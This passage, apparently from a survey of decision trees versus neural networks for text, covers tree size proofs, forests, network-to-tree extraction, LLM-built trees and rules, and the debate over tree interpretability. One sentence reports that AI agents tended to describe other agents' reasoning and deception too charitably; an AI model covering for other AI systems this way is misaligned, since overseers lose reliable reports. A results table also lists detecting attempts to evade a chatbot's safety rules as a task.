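Trees came out ahead on wheat and corn in both experiments. The word "wheat" is a very good sign that a story belongs in the wheat category, and a tree can check for it with one test. No single word identifies stories about interest rates as well. Joachims also tried medical abstracts, where the link between words and categories is looser. C4.5 scored 50.0 per cent on these, below every other method, and overfitted heavily when it had more than 500 words to choose from. The best support vector machine scored 66.0 per cent.

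Joachims's explanation was that almost every word carries a little evidence about a text's category, so a good classifier has to combine evidence from many words. For the acquisitions category, he ranked 9,962 words by information gain and trained a simple classifier on only those ranked below the top 4,000. It still did much better than chance. A Reuters story has about 200 words on average, and a short path through a decision tree can use only a few of them.

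A person can read the winning classifier in Dumais and colleagues' experiment, which was neither a tree nor a neural network. For the interest category, its largest positive weights are on "prime" (0.70), "rate" (0.67) and "interest" (0.63), and its largest negative weight is on "dlrs" (−0.71), an abbreviation of "dollars". Each word has its own weight, so this is a local representation. The Reuters results are therefore evidence against trees, but not evidence that text needs distributed representations.

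### How splitting uses up the data

Each test in a decision tree divides the training examples, so later tests have fewer to work with. Filimonov and Harper's tree divided 35 million words among 1.8 million leaves, leaving about 19 examples per leaf on average to estimate probabilities for a vocabulary of about 50,000 words. The program can supplement these examples with data from nodes higher up the same path, but not from other branches.

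Dupont and Rosenfeld (1997), in *Lattice based language models*, explain why a decision tree's splits waste evidence. An early test may send two pieces of text down different branches even though they are closely related in every way that matters for the next word. Neither then helps with predictions for the other. Pruning leaves more examples in each leaf, but only by discarding distinctions that later tests had made.

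### Why trees repeat themselves

Even with unlimited data, some simple rules need huge trees. Dumais and colleagues give "(interest AND rate) OR (quarterly)" as an example of a rule for the interest category. Suppose a longer rule of this kind has k pairs of words, and a story belongs in the category if it contains both words of at least one pair:

(a₁ and b₁) or (a₂ and b₂) or … or (aₖ and bₖ)

The natural tree tests a₁ first. If a₁ is present, it tests b₁, and if that is present too, the answer is yes. The first pair can fail because a₁ is missing or because a₁ is present without b₁. These cases lie on different branches, and each branch needs its own copy of the tree for the remaining pairs. If T(k) is the number of tests in the tree for k pairs, then T(k) = 2 + 2T(k − 1), with T(0) = 0. This gives 2 tests for one pair, 6 for two, 14 for three and 2,046 for ten, or 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 in general.

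No ordering of the tests avoids this exponential growth. With k pairs, there are 2ᵏ ways for a story to contain exactly one word from each pair, and the right answer for all of them is no. If two of these combinations ended at the same leaf, they would differ on some pair, so that one has a without b and the other has b without a. Their shared path could not test either word, because that test would send them down different branches. Adding b to the first story would therefore leave it on the same path with the answer no, even though it now contains a complete pair and the answer should be yes. A correct tree therefore needs a separate leaf for each combination, or at least 2ᵏ "no" leaves. For ten pairs that is 1,024 "no" leaves, and since the tree also has at least one "yes" leaf, it needs at least 1,024 tests.

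A neural network needs ten hidden units and one output unit to check whether a text contains both words of any of ten pairs. The inputs aᵢ and bᵢ stand for the two words of pair i, and each is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is absent. Hidden unit i computes max(0, aᵢ + bᵢ − 1), which is 1 only when both words occur. The output unit adds the ten results, and a total above zero means yes.

Copying also makes the shortage of data worse. Suppose each of the 20 words appears in half of the stories, independently of the others. The natural tree contains 512 copies of the test for a₁₀. A story reaches the least used copy only if it contains a but not b from each of the first nine pairs, which happens in one story in 4⁹, or 262,144. Out of a million training stories, about four would reach that copy. By contrast, the network's tenth hidden unit receives a₁₀ and b₁₀ from every story, whatever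 the other words are.

This kind of reuse is the main benefit of a distributed code. In the tree, every story ends at exactly one leaf, so the leaves are a local representation of whole stories, with a separate leaf for each combination that matters. In the network, a story is a pattern over ten units, and what the network learns about one pair applies regardless of which other pairs the story contains. Ling's past-tense trees lacked this kind of reuse and had to learn the same endings again for stems of different lengths.

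Parts can be reused and still have clear labels, though. Each hidden unit in this network detects one pair of words, so anyone could label it. A list of ten rules would be just as short and even easier to read. The proof also assumes that each test checks for a single word. If a test could check for a pair, ten tests would be enough.

Builders of tree language models knew about the problem. Corduneanu describes the pylon, a structure Bahl and colleagues had already used, in which branches can rejoin. A pylon can combine several simple tests without creating a new group of examples for every combination of answers. It is not strictly a tree, but a person can still follow it from top to bottom.

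### Forests

Combining many trees also reduces the damage from splitting. Xu and Jelinek grew 100 trees, randomly choosing which word positions each split could use and how the search for a split began, and averaged the trees' probabilities. The forest's perplexity on new text was 129.7, compared with 163.3 for the single tree and 145.0 for the trigram model. Two word sequences that are separated early in one tree may share a leaf in another, so averaging can use evidence that a single tree would leave out.

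News sorting showed a similar gain. Dumais and colleagues cite 87.8 per cent for 100 trees grown by boosting, which concentrates each new tree on examples that earlier trees got wrong. Their own linear support vector machine scored 87.0 per cent over all 118 categories.

Filimonov and Harper thought it impractical to use 100 trees as large as theirs, and looked for a few that would work well together. Their single tree using the three previous words had a perplexity of 204.9, compared with 161.7 for the matching n-gram model. Adding smaller trees that used shorter contexts lowered the perplexity to 155.7, and including grammatical tags lowered it to 147.1.

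Xu and Jelinek's forest makes each prediction by averaging over 100 leaves, so no single path leads to it. Each path is still readable, but it contributes only a hundredth of the answer, and different trees may have tested different words. The forest is itself a distributed representation, because it spreads each word sequence over 100 leaves.

### Programs in place of single-word tests

*Probabilistic Model for Code with Decision Trees* (Raychev, Bielik and Vechev, 2016) provides the best evidence that a readable model can compete with neural networks on text. It describes Deep3, which uses decision trees to predict the next element of a computer program. The trees' tests are more powerful because they use small programs that move around the code's syntax tree, for instance to an earlier use of the same variable, and collect what they find there as context. The trees are therefore not limited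 to testing fixed positions. Deep3 predicted elements of JavaScript with over 82 per cent accuracy and elements of Python with over 69 per cent.

In *Program Synthesis for Character Level Language Modeling* (2017), Bielik, Raychev and Vechev modeled raw text one character at a time. Their method searches for a program that selects which earlier characters to use as context, and the program can branch as a decision tree does. The model then predicts the next character from counts of which characters followed the same context in the training text. A person can inspect and change the program, and look up the counts behind any prediction.

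On the source code of the Linux kernel, the learned program needed 1.53 bits per character, where fewer bits mean better predictions. The best of the LSTMs that Bielik and colleagues trained for comparison needed 2.05. LSTMs are neural networks that read text in order and keep a memory of what came before. On Wikipedia text, the program needed 1.62 bits, slightly better than the 1.67 of a well-known LSTM from 2013, but the best networks of 2016 had already reached about 1.4.

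The difference between the two results is consistent with how the method works. Source code has brackets, indentation and repeated names that a short program can search for. Ordinary prose has fewer such markers, and predicting it depends in large part on the meanings of words, which are hard to capture with instructions for moving through characters. Later researchers tried to address this by having language models write the questions in a tree.

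## Building decision trees from neural networks, 1996 to 2026

Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to combine a neural network's accuracy with a decision tree's readability by using networks to build trees. A trained network can label any number of new examples, so a tree that learns from it need not run short of data in its lower branches. That shortage was one reason trees did badly on language.

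### Copying a network with TREPAN

Craven, whose thesis set out the case against networks, also worked on a remedy. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) describes TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree from a network's answers without using its weights.

TREPAN first replaces the labels on the training examples with the network's predictions, because the aim is to copy the network, including its mistakes. It then chooses tests much as C4.5 does. When too few examples reach a point in the tree, TREPAN generates random ones that meet the conditions on the path to that point, such as one feature being present and another absent, and uses the network to label them. Every test is therefore based on at least 1,000 examples, however deep it is in the tree.

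TREPAN's tests can also be broader than C4.5's, because it starts with the best single condition and adds others to form tests such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". To decide where to add the next test, it multiplies the share of examples that reach a leaf by the share of those on which the tree and the network give different answers. A leaf that receives 30 per cent of examples, with different answers on 20 per cent of them, scores 0.06. TREPAN expands it before a leaf that scores 0.05 because it receives 10 per cent of examples, with different answers on half. Growth stops at 15 tests, or earlier if the network gives nearly all the examples at each leaf the same answer.

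Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity, the share of new examples on which the tree gives the same answer as the network. None of their four tasks involved ordinary text. The table shows accuracy and fidelity in per cent, and the average number of tests per tree.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | C4.5 tests | TREPAN tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
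| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 20.1 | 11.2 |

On every task, the tree copied from the network was more accurate than the tree learned from the data alone, but less accurate than the network. It also had fewer tests, although each test could contain several conditions. On the protein-coding task, the copied tree had 36 conditions and C4.5's tree had 155, but on the promoter task the copied tree had more, about 24 compared with 11.

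TREPAN would be harder to apply to text because it draws the value of each feature separately, according to how often that value occurs in the training data. If the features were words, its queries to the network would be random collections of words that nobody would write.

On the promoter task, the tree and the network disagreed about one example in seven, and in those cases the tree's path cannot explain the network's answer. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin later used this problem in her general argument against explaining opaque models after the fact. Even a tree that always agreed with the network might not show how the network reaches its answers. The three-test tree for "not good" and the other short reviews matches every answer of both the counting network and the separating network, which work differently.

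### Soft decision trees

In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) proposed replacing the network with the tree, so that the mismatch between them would no longer matter. Hinton had argued for distributed representations in 1986, but he and Frosst accepted much of the criticism of them and wrote that "it seems wise to abandon the idea" of explaining a network's decisions unit by unit.

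Each test in their tree is a single sigmoid unit that takes in the whole input and outputs the probability of taking the right-hand branch. Each leaf holds a fixed set of probabilities for the possible answers. Training adjusts all the tests at once, instead of choosing them one at a time from the top. To copy a network, the tree is trained on a mixture of the true labels and the network's probabilities, a technique called distillation. The network's probabilities contain information that the labels lack, such as that a badly written 3 looks a little like an 8.

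The main test used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The network classified 99.21 per cent of new images correctly. A soft tree eight tests deep scored 94.45 per cent when trained on the labels alone and 96.76 per cent when also trained to copy the network. Copying closed about half of the gap, but the tree still made about four times as many errors as the network. On a set of measurements of printed letters, copying raised the tree's accuracy from 78.0 to 81.0 per cent, while the networks it copied scored 95.9 per cent.

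Frosst and Hinton take the tree's answer from the most probable leaf. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but an explanation would then have to include all 255 tests in a tree of this depth, instead of the eight on one path.

Each of those eight tests has a weight for every one of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image, so a path involves 6,272 weights. People can make sense of them because the weights of one test form a picture. One test that separates 3s from 8s has its strongest weights in the two places where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. Frosst and Hinton chose mostly spatial data for this reason. With text, each test would be a list of weights for thousands of words, which a reader would have to work through at every step.

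### Automata from networks that read text

The soft trees take inputs of a fixed size, but text can be any length. Recurrent networks, such as LSTMs, update a list of numbers called the state after each symbol. A finite automaton is a readable model that also processes symbols in order. It has a limited set of states and moves between them according to the symbol it reads. For example, an automaton needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", to check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s.

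In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) used L\*, an existing procedure that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of question. The first is whether a particular string belongs to the language, which can be answered by running the network. The second is whether a proposed automaton is correct. Nobody can check this against every possible string, so Weiss and colleagues built a second, rough automaton by grouping the network's states. When the two automata disagreed about a string, the researchers ran the network on it. If the proposed automaton was wrong, they gave L\* the string as a counterexample. Otherwise, they divided one of the groups of states more finely.

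This worked well on small artificial languages. Weiss and colleagues trained networks on languages defined by random automata with ten states and a three-letter alphabet. Nearly all the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states, and on average they agreed with their networks on at least 99.8 per cent of test strings, including strings of 1,000 letters. An older method that divides the range of each number in the state into equal intervals often produced automata with more than 60,000 states for the same networks.

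The method also found errors that ordinary testing had missed. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, classified all 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, the method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds. But the method failed to extract an accurate automaton from this network. The last one it proposed had 134 states and was hardly better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small automaton to represent.

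### Networks that are already trees

Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, showed how to rewrite some networks as decision trees that give exactly the same outputs. The simplest case is a network whose units compute max(0, z), so that each is either off, with an output of zero, or on. For any given pattern of on and off units, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs. The tree tests whether each unit is on, layer by layer, and each leaf holds the weighted sum for one pattern.

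The counting network is small enough to convert by hand. Its first hidden unit, max(0, g + n), is on if the review contains "good" (g) or "not" (n), and its second, max(0, g + n − 1), is on if it contains both. The tree first tests whether either word occurs. If neither does, the output is 0 and the review is classified as unfavourable. Otherwise, the tree tests whether both occur. With only one of them, the output is g + n = 1, and with both it is (g + n) − 2(g + n − 1) = 0. The tree has two tests and three leaves because the second unit can never be on while the first is off.

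The separating network converts into a different tree, which tests whether "good" occurs without "not" and then whether "not" occurs without "good". An exact tree is faithful as well as accurate, so it reveals a difference between the two networks that no measurement of fidelity could detect.

The tree can be very large, because a network with m on-off units has up to 2ᵐ patterns of activation, and a full path contains m tests, one for every unit. Aytekin notes that a first layer of only 64 units gives 2⁶⁴ branches, about 18 billion billion, though many of these may be impossible or redundant. In one example, a network with four hidden units learned to approximate y = x², and removing contradictory tests reduced its tree from 16 leaves to five. Aytekin could see from the remaining thresholds that the network had not learned that the curve is symmetrical. But this network's input was a single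 number, so every test compared that number with a threshold. In a text model, each test would use a weighted combination of the whole input, with no label for what it tested.

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence for all networks of max(0, z) units whose connections run only forwards. The result also extends to smooth functions such as the sigmoid, but Aytekin concedes that the tree would need infinitely many branches at a single unit and may not be useful. Aytekin's derivation covers recurrent networks but not attention, which large language models use to combine information from different tokens.

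Conversely, a network can be a compact way to represent a very large tree. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed that M neurons are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves whose tests use weighted sums of features.

So a model is not transparent just because it is a tree. The argument against networks relied on trees having named tests and short paths, and an exact tree for a large network has neither. Conversion can make a network harder to read. The network that detected ten pairs of words had ten hidden units that anyone could label. Each unit can be on or off independently of the others, so the exact tree has 1,024 leaves before pruning.

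### Tests suggested by a language model

*Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training* (Singh, Askari and colleagues, 2022) introduced Aug-Tree, which uses a large language model to improve a decision tree's tests. Aug-Tree begins each test with the single most useful word or phrase, as an ordinary tree program would. It then asks OpenAI's GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases and drops any that would make the split worse. A test for "not good" might become a test for any of "not good", "bad", "poor" and "dull". The finished tree only looks up phrases, so it doesn't need a language model to make predictions.

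This partly solves the problem of trees wasting evidence, because reviews that express the same opinion in different words can now follow the same branch. Three doctoral students rated how well the additions matched the original phrase, and their average ratings for four collections of text ranged from 4.2 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 1.3 for random pairings. A reader who disagrees with an addition can delete it.

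The gain in accuracy over ordinary trees was small for financial news and larger for emotions in tweets. All the trees did worse than a second model by Singh and colleagues, which uses a language model to give each phrase a weight and then adds up the weights. On two sets of film reviews, this additive model got 81.6 and 86.9 per cent right. Asking GPT-3 directly gave 82.7 and 90.5 per cent, and BERT, a smaller language model trained further on each task, reached 87.5 and 92.4. The trees were therefore further behind the neural models than the additive model was.

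### Questions answered by a language model

Grari, Arni and colleagues (2025) went further in *ACT*. Each test in their Agentic Classification Tree is a yes-or-no question in plain English, which a language model answers for each new text. One of their trees diagnoses tuberculosis from patients' descriptions of their symptoms, with questions about signs such as coughing up blood.

The program has to find these questions. Its first is whether an example belongs to "the positive class", which it leaves undefined. The language model's answers divide the examples into two groups, and the program measures how mixed the labels in each group are. The language model then compares up to 50 correctly sorted examples with up to 50 wrongly sorted ones from each group and describes how they differ. A further step uses this description to rewrite the question. After 10 or 20 rounds, the program keeps the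 question that separated the labels best and repeats the process on each branch.

Grari and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with four small language models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. "Direct prompting" means asking the model to reason step by step and then answer, and "tuned prompt" means doing the same with up to eight worked examples chosen by a program. The word tree is an ordinary decision tree that tests how prominent a word is in the text. The question tree's figures are for the better of two settings.

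| Task | Direct prompting | Tuned prompt | Question tree | Word tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis | 62.3 | 65.1 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| Spam | 89.4 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Attempts to evade a chatbot's safety rules | 84.5 | 90.4 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Bank customers likely to leave | 49.8 | 54.1 | 65.2 | 63.2 |
| Film reviews | 94.1 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 66.8 |

The question trees beat direct prompting on every task, and Grari and colleagues limited them to between two and four levels. On the tuberculosis task, the deeper trees needed about three questions per patient, each around 80 characters long. Few decision trees for language have been this easy to understand as a whole.

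How much the tree explains depends on how much easier its questions are than the original task. For tuberculosis, the language models diagnosed poorly on their own, and the tree added about ten points by identifying which symptoms mattered in these data. A doctor can read that knowledge in the tree and object to it. For film reviews, the language models were already right 94.1 per cent of the time, and the tree added only one point. The word tree, which has no language model to handle negation or irony, was nearly 30 points behind. Almost all of the skill in judging reviews is therefore in the tests. The method allows the test "Did the reviewer like the film?", which is the whole task, and a tree that relied on it would be as opaque as the language model.

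A question's wording describes the intended test, but the result depends on how the language model handles that wording. Suppose a patient writes "I have never coughed up blood" and the model answers yes to a question about coughing up blood. A reader can find the mistake on the path and contest the diagnosis, which is an advantage over a bare answer. But the path does not show why the model made the mistake or which other patients it will affect. By contrast, anyone can work out in advance the result of a test for a word or phrase on any text. Grari and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's inconsistencies and invented facts can still affect their trees.

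### Rules written as code

A language model can also write the tests as code and then play no part in applying them. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (Kumar, Cohen and Cohen, 2026) mentions a practical reason for this. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026, its researchers used AI agents to help design simple text patterns for sorting messages. They did not have the agents sort the messages themselves because METR had found that the agents tended to describe other agents' reasoning and deception too charitably.

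Kumar and colleagues' program, CLIPPER, shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule in the form of a short piece of Python code. It scores the rule on all the training data and keeps it if it helps. It then gives more weight to the examples that the current rules get wrong, draws a new sample and asks for another rule. The result is a set of weighted rules instead of a tree. To classify a text, the program adds the weights of the rules that match it to a fixed starting value. One task was to work out which medical calculator a doctor would need, given a patient's notes. A rule for this task searches the notes for a high level of creatinine, a substance doctors use to assess the kidneys.

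On five spam and review tasks with 750 training examples, CLIPPER had an error rate of 16.4 per cent when its rules could only check for words, compared with 26.0 per cent for a conventional rule-learning program that used the same kind of condition. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the language model's background knowledge. Their experiments on tables of data support this, since replacing the names of features and categories with meaningless codes raised the average error from 22.7 to 23.8 per cent. The rule sets in those experiments were short, with medians between 4.5 and 13.5 rules. On text, Kumar and colleagues mainly compare CLIPPER with other rule learners, not with a language model that reads each message itself, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by using readable rules.

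In *From Prompts to Trees*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) used language models to build decision trees, but only for tabular data. They found that the models were better at writing separate rules than whole paths through a tree, so their program collects the rules and arranges them into a tree using a few labelled examples. The language model then reviews each path and can change the answer at the end of it. The finished tree makes predictions without a language model, but some of its answers may come from the language model rather than from the data.

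*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) compares a rule-based system with neural models on text. A Tsetlin machine classifies a text by the votes of many small rules, each of which checks for a combination of words. Gao and colleagues had GPT-4o write example texts for narrow themes, such as film reviews that praise the plot, and extracted typical words for each theme. When a new text matches a theme, the program adds that theme's words to the text before the rules vote. The system scored 94.45 per cent on Reuters stories in 52 categories, against 94.26 for BERT. BERT scored higher on long film reviews (93.46 against 92.10) and on single sentences from reviews (94.00 against 85.24). The gap on single sentences fits the earlier finding that trees do best where individual words indicate the category.

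These rules are harder to follow than they look. The first stage alone had 150 for each theme, and some depend on words that the text does not contain. In one of the paper's examples, the program matched the sentence "Talks between the two nations collapsed over unresolved objections" to a theme about business negotiations and added words including "proposal" and "conflict". A rule that requires both words then helped to classify the sentence as business news. A reader can trace each of these steps without a language model, but the link between the sentence and the word "proposal" comes from texts that GPT-4o made up.

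## The dispute over whether decision trees are transparent, 2001 to 2026

Researchers converted neural networks into decision trees because they believed people can understand trees. By 2001, statisticians and computer scientists widely shared this belief, based mostly on examples. Critics have since asked how much a reader can learn from a path through a tree, and other researchers have proved theorems about parts of the dispute.

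### The case for trees

Breiman, a statistician who helped invent one of the standard tree-learning programs, gave trees an A+ for interpretability in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) and supported the grade with an anecdote. In the late 1970s, Breiman studied why criminal cases in Colorado took so long, grew a large tree to predict the time from arraignment to sentencing, and explained it to the state's judges. One test in the tree separated out cases from "District N", where delays were longer. Breiman deliberately didn't mention this, but on the way out heard one judge claim to another to have always known that the people in District N were dragging their feet.

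Breiman gave trees only a B for prediction. On ten data sets, a single tree made more errors than a random forest, which predicts by taking a vote among many trees. The tree misclassified 12.4 per cent of printed letters and the forest 3.4 per cent. The gap was small for diabetes, where the tree's error rate was 25.3 per cent and the forest's 24.2 per cent. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because hardly anyone can untangle a vote among 100 trees. He concluded that simple models are generally not the most accurate, and advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the model.

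People concerned with safety drew a different lesson from the same trade-off. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the view that engineers should distrust neural networks in safety-related work, even ones that are very accurate on the available data, because nobody can feasibly prove that a network will perform well on every possible input.

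Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, gave the best-known example of why this might matter. A bank uses a learning program to judge mortgage applications and hides the applicants' race from it, but approvals for black applicants keep falling. In a trial with ten equally qualified people, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the program is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. Decision trees, they wrote, are "much more transparent to programmer inspection", so if the program were a decision tree, an auditor might discover that it was using addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

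The example is imaginary, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky cite a statistics textbook for the claim about trees. It also shows that an auditor has to search the whole tree for suspicious tests, instead of following one applicant's path, and must already know that an address can reveal race, because the word "race" would appear nowhere in the tree.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for readable models and first criticised the practice of explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one. If the second model agrees with the first 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong. Even if the two always agreed, they could reach their predictions in different ways. Models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again mostly use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the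 American data. The second model could therefore reproduce the predictions by using race, and lead a defendant to believe that race was the reason when the original model had never used it.

Rudin also called Breiman's trade-off a myth. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to assess prisoners, needs more than 130 facts about each person. A list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes predicts new arrests equally well. A computer checks the rules in order and stops at the first that fits, so a rule list resembles a tree with one long branch. Using fewer inputs also reduces clerical errors. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake.

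However, Rudin limited the claim to structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age, and raw text does not come in that form. Rudin's work on electrical failures in New York used free-text repair tickets, and the most accurate models were simple, but the team had spent many rounds turning messy records into meaningful features. Rudin also did not give a general definition of an interpretable model or claim that every tree is one.

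### How large a tree can a person read?

Lipton denied that trees are "intrinsically interpretable". A person can hold only so much in mind, so a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. This is plainly true of the model as a whole for the rule with ten pairs of words, where the natural tree has 2,046 tests and a network needs ten hidden units. It is less clear for a single answer, because no path in that tree has more than 20 tests and the network also has to take account of 20 words.

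The philosopher Tim Räz tried to work out what makes a small tree readable. A tree divides all possible inputs into regions and gives every input in a region the same answer. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, points out that an arbitrary division could be very hard to describe, but that a tree describes each region by the tests that lead to it. One can also draw a tree for any number of features, whereas nobody can draw the graph of a function with 50 inputs. This matters for text, where the vocabulary may run to thousands of words, because a reader can ignore every word the tree does not test.

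Räz compared trees with linear models. Someone who knows how a linear model responds to a change in one input knows how it responds to that change everywhere. But they can't infer how a tree behaves in one region from how it behaves in a neighbouring one, so a reader who has followed a hundred paths through a large tree may still be unable to predict the result of another.

Räz concluded that the good reputation of trees "applies to small trees only". A tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite set of examples perfectly, however complicated the pattern, and a sufficiently complicated function is not understandable in any format. Räz argued that understanding fades gradually as the tree grows, and did not name a size at which trees stop being readable.

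A few experiments have measured how well people read trees. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) asked people to solve problems with decision trees, written rules and decision tables, which set out combinations of conditions in a grid. They were more accurate, faster and more confident with the tables than with the trees. In 2016 Piltaver and colleagues put 98 questions about trees to 69 people. The most important factor was how deep in the tree a reader had to go to find the answer. That fits the distinction between the size of a tree and the length of a path, and suggests that a big tree with short paths may still be usable for one case at a time. Both experiments compared readable formats with one another, so they do not show how much better a person understands a tree than a network.

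### What the names on the tests tell a reader

A small tree with clear labels can still mislead. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022), John Wentworth argued that much of the apparent clarity of traditional models comes from labels that have no effect on the models' calculations. His example is a well-known diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The mathematics would be the same if the labels were random strings or described somebody's sleep.

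Wentworth holds that interpretability means connecting the inside of a model to things in the world. For a neural network, this might mean finding a neuron that responds reliably to trees (the plants). For a traditional model, the equivalent would be to erase the labels and work out from the model alone what each part stands for. Wentworth considers this just as hard, and thinks neural networks have the advantage of looking as hard to understand as they are.

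The argument is about causal and probabilistic diagrams, and only part of it applies to decision trees. The mathematics of the sprinkler diagram does not define "season". But anyone can apply a decision tree's test for the word "not" to a new text. If somebody renamed it "test 17", a programmer could still see from the code that it looks for "not", because the test operates directly on the input.

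Many of the more accurate trees for language lack this protection. Magerman's parser tested bits of a learned code, which had no names to erase. In the trees of Grari and colleagues, the wording of each question is a label in Wentworth's sense, because a language model produces the answer.

Even a clear test doesn't show why it helps to predict the answer. Lipton describes a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have endangered them. A doctor who could read the model would have a good chance of noticing the problem, but would have to supply the reason, because the model contains only the association. Breiman's judge also had to supply the reason for the longer delays that the tree recorded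 in District N, which might have come from idle officials, harder cases or too few courtrooms.

Another reason for caution is Breiman's earlier finding that removing a random 2 or 3 per cent of the training examples can produce a tree that looks quite different but makes almost the same number of errors. Neural networks behave similarly. Breiman trained a small one 100 times from different starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. If several trees with different tests predict equally well, the tests in any one of them are weak evidence about what matters in the world, though they still correctly describe how that tree works. Räz therefore sets both problems aside as questions about understanding the world with a model, not about understanding the model itself.

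In the comments on Wentworth's post, a researcher in program synthesis, the field that builds software to write programs, objected that real examples contradict the post's title. One example was Deep3, which predicts program code with decision trees. The researcher said that such methods had matched the best character-level language models of their day, and that being able to trace an answer back through a tree "counts as victory" over neural networks. The claim about matching performance is true for source code, but on Wikipedia text the best networks of 2016 already outperformed the related method by Bielik and colleagues.

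Another commenter doubted that a tree imitating GPT-3 would be much use to a reader. Anyone could trace a decision back through it, but they would probably have to run it to predict what it would do in a new situation. The researcher replied that the same is true of any large piece of software. This was a substantial concession, because people who build and maintain large programs rely on structure and documentation that programmers put there, and a learned tree has neither.

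Another comment on Wentworth's post proposed comparing how many unlabelled parts each kind of model needs for the same task. If a structured model needs five and a network needs 5,000, the structured model is obviously easier to understand. If they need a trillion and a quadrillion, the structured model may still be easier in some technical sense, but nobody can understand either. The commenter agreed with Wentworth's main point but thought the title was too strong.

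### Tests that make no difference

The critics so far accept that a short path with clear tests explains an answer. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, showed that such a path often includes more feature values than the explanation needs. They define an explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the answer whatever the other features are, and that no longer guarantees it if any value is dropped.

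A tree for the rule "(a and b) or (c and d)" can test a, b, c and d in turn. An input with a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 1 goes through all four tests before the tree outputs yes, although c = 1 and d = 1 guarantee that answer whatever the values of a and b. Pruning can't fix this, because other inputs need the tests on a and b. With more pairs, more tests can be irrelevant: if there are ten pairs, a story that contains only the first word of each of the first nine, and both words of the tenth, goes through 20 tests, 18 of which are irrelevant to the answer.

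The method of Izza and colleagues finds the irrelevant tests by going back up the path from the bottom. At each test, it lets the feature take any value and checks whether the tree could reach a different answer. In the example, letting either d or c vary allows the answer no, so the method keeps both. Letting b vary doesn't change the answer, so it drops b. It also drops the test on a, because with c and d fixed, both branches of that test lead to yes.

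They ran this check on trees from two learning programs and reported results for 30 data sets. On average, 32.1 per cent of paths had at least one unnecessary test in trees from IAI, a commercial program that they limited to six tests per path. The average was 46.9 per cent for ITI, an older program that grew deeper trees. The table gives the results for three of the data sets.

| Data set | Program | Accuracy (%) | Paths | Paths with an unnecessary test (%) |
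|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | IAI | 75 | 32 | 37 |
| Spam emails | ITI | 91 | 72 | 76 |
| Mushrooms | IAI | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Mushrooms | ITI | 100 | 12 | 50 |
| Printed letters | IAI | 58 | 64 | 1 |
| Printed letters | ITI | 68 | 2,429 | 6 |

Of these datasets, the spam data are the closest to ordinary text. The more accurate of the two spam trees was also the more redundant, and its redundant paths covered 98 per cent of all possible inputs. On average, about a quarter of the tests on those paths were unnecessary. The trees for letters had little redundancy, but one had 2,429 paths, which is far too many to read.

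Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, found the same problem in trees that a program had proved the best possible for their size, and in examples from textbooks. One textbook tree predicts whether someone will read a message. For a short follow-up by a known author, the path tests all three properties and ends in "reads". But the tree predicts "reads" for every short message by a known author, whether or not it starts a new thread.

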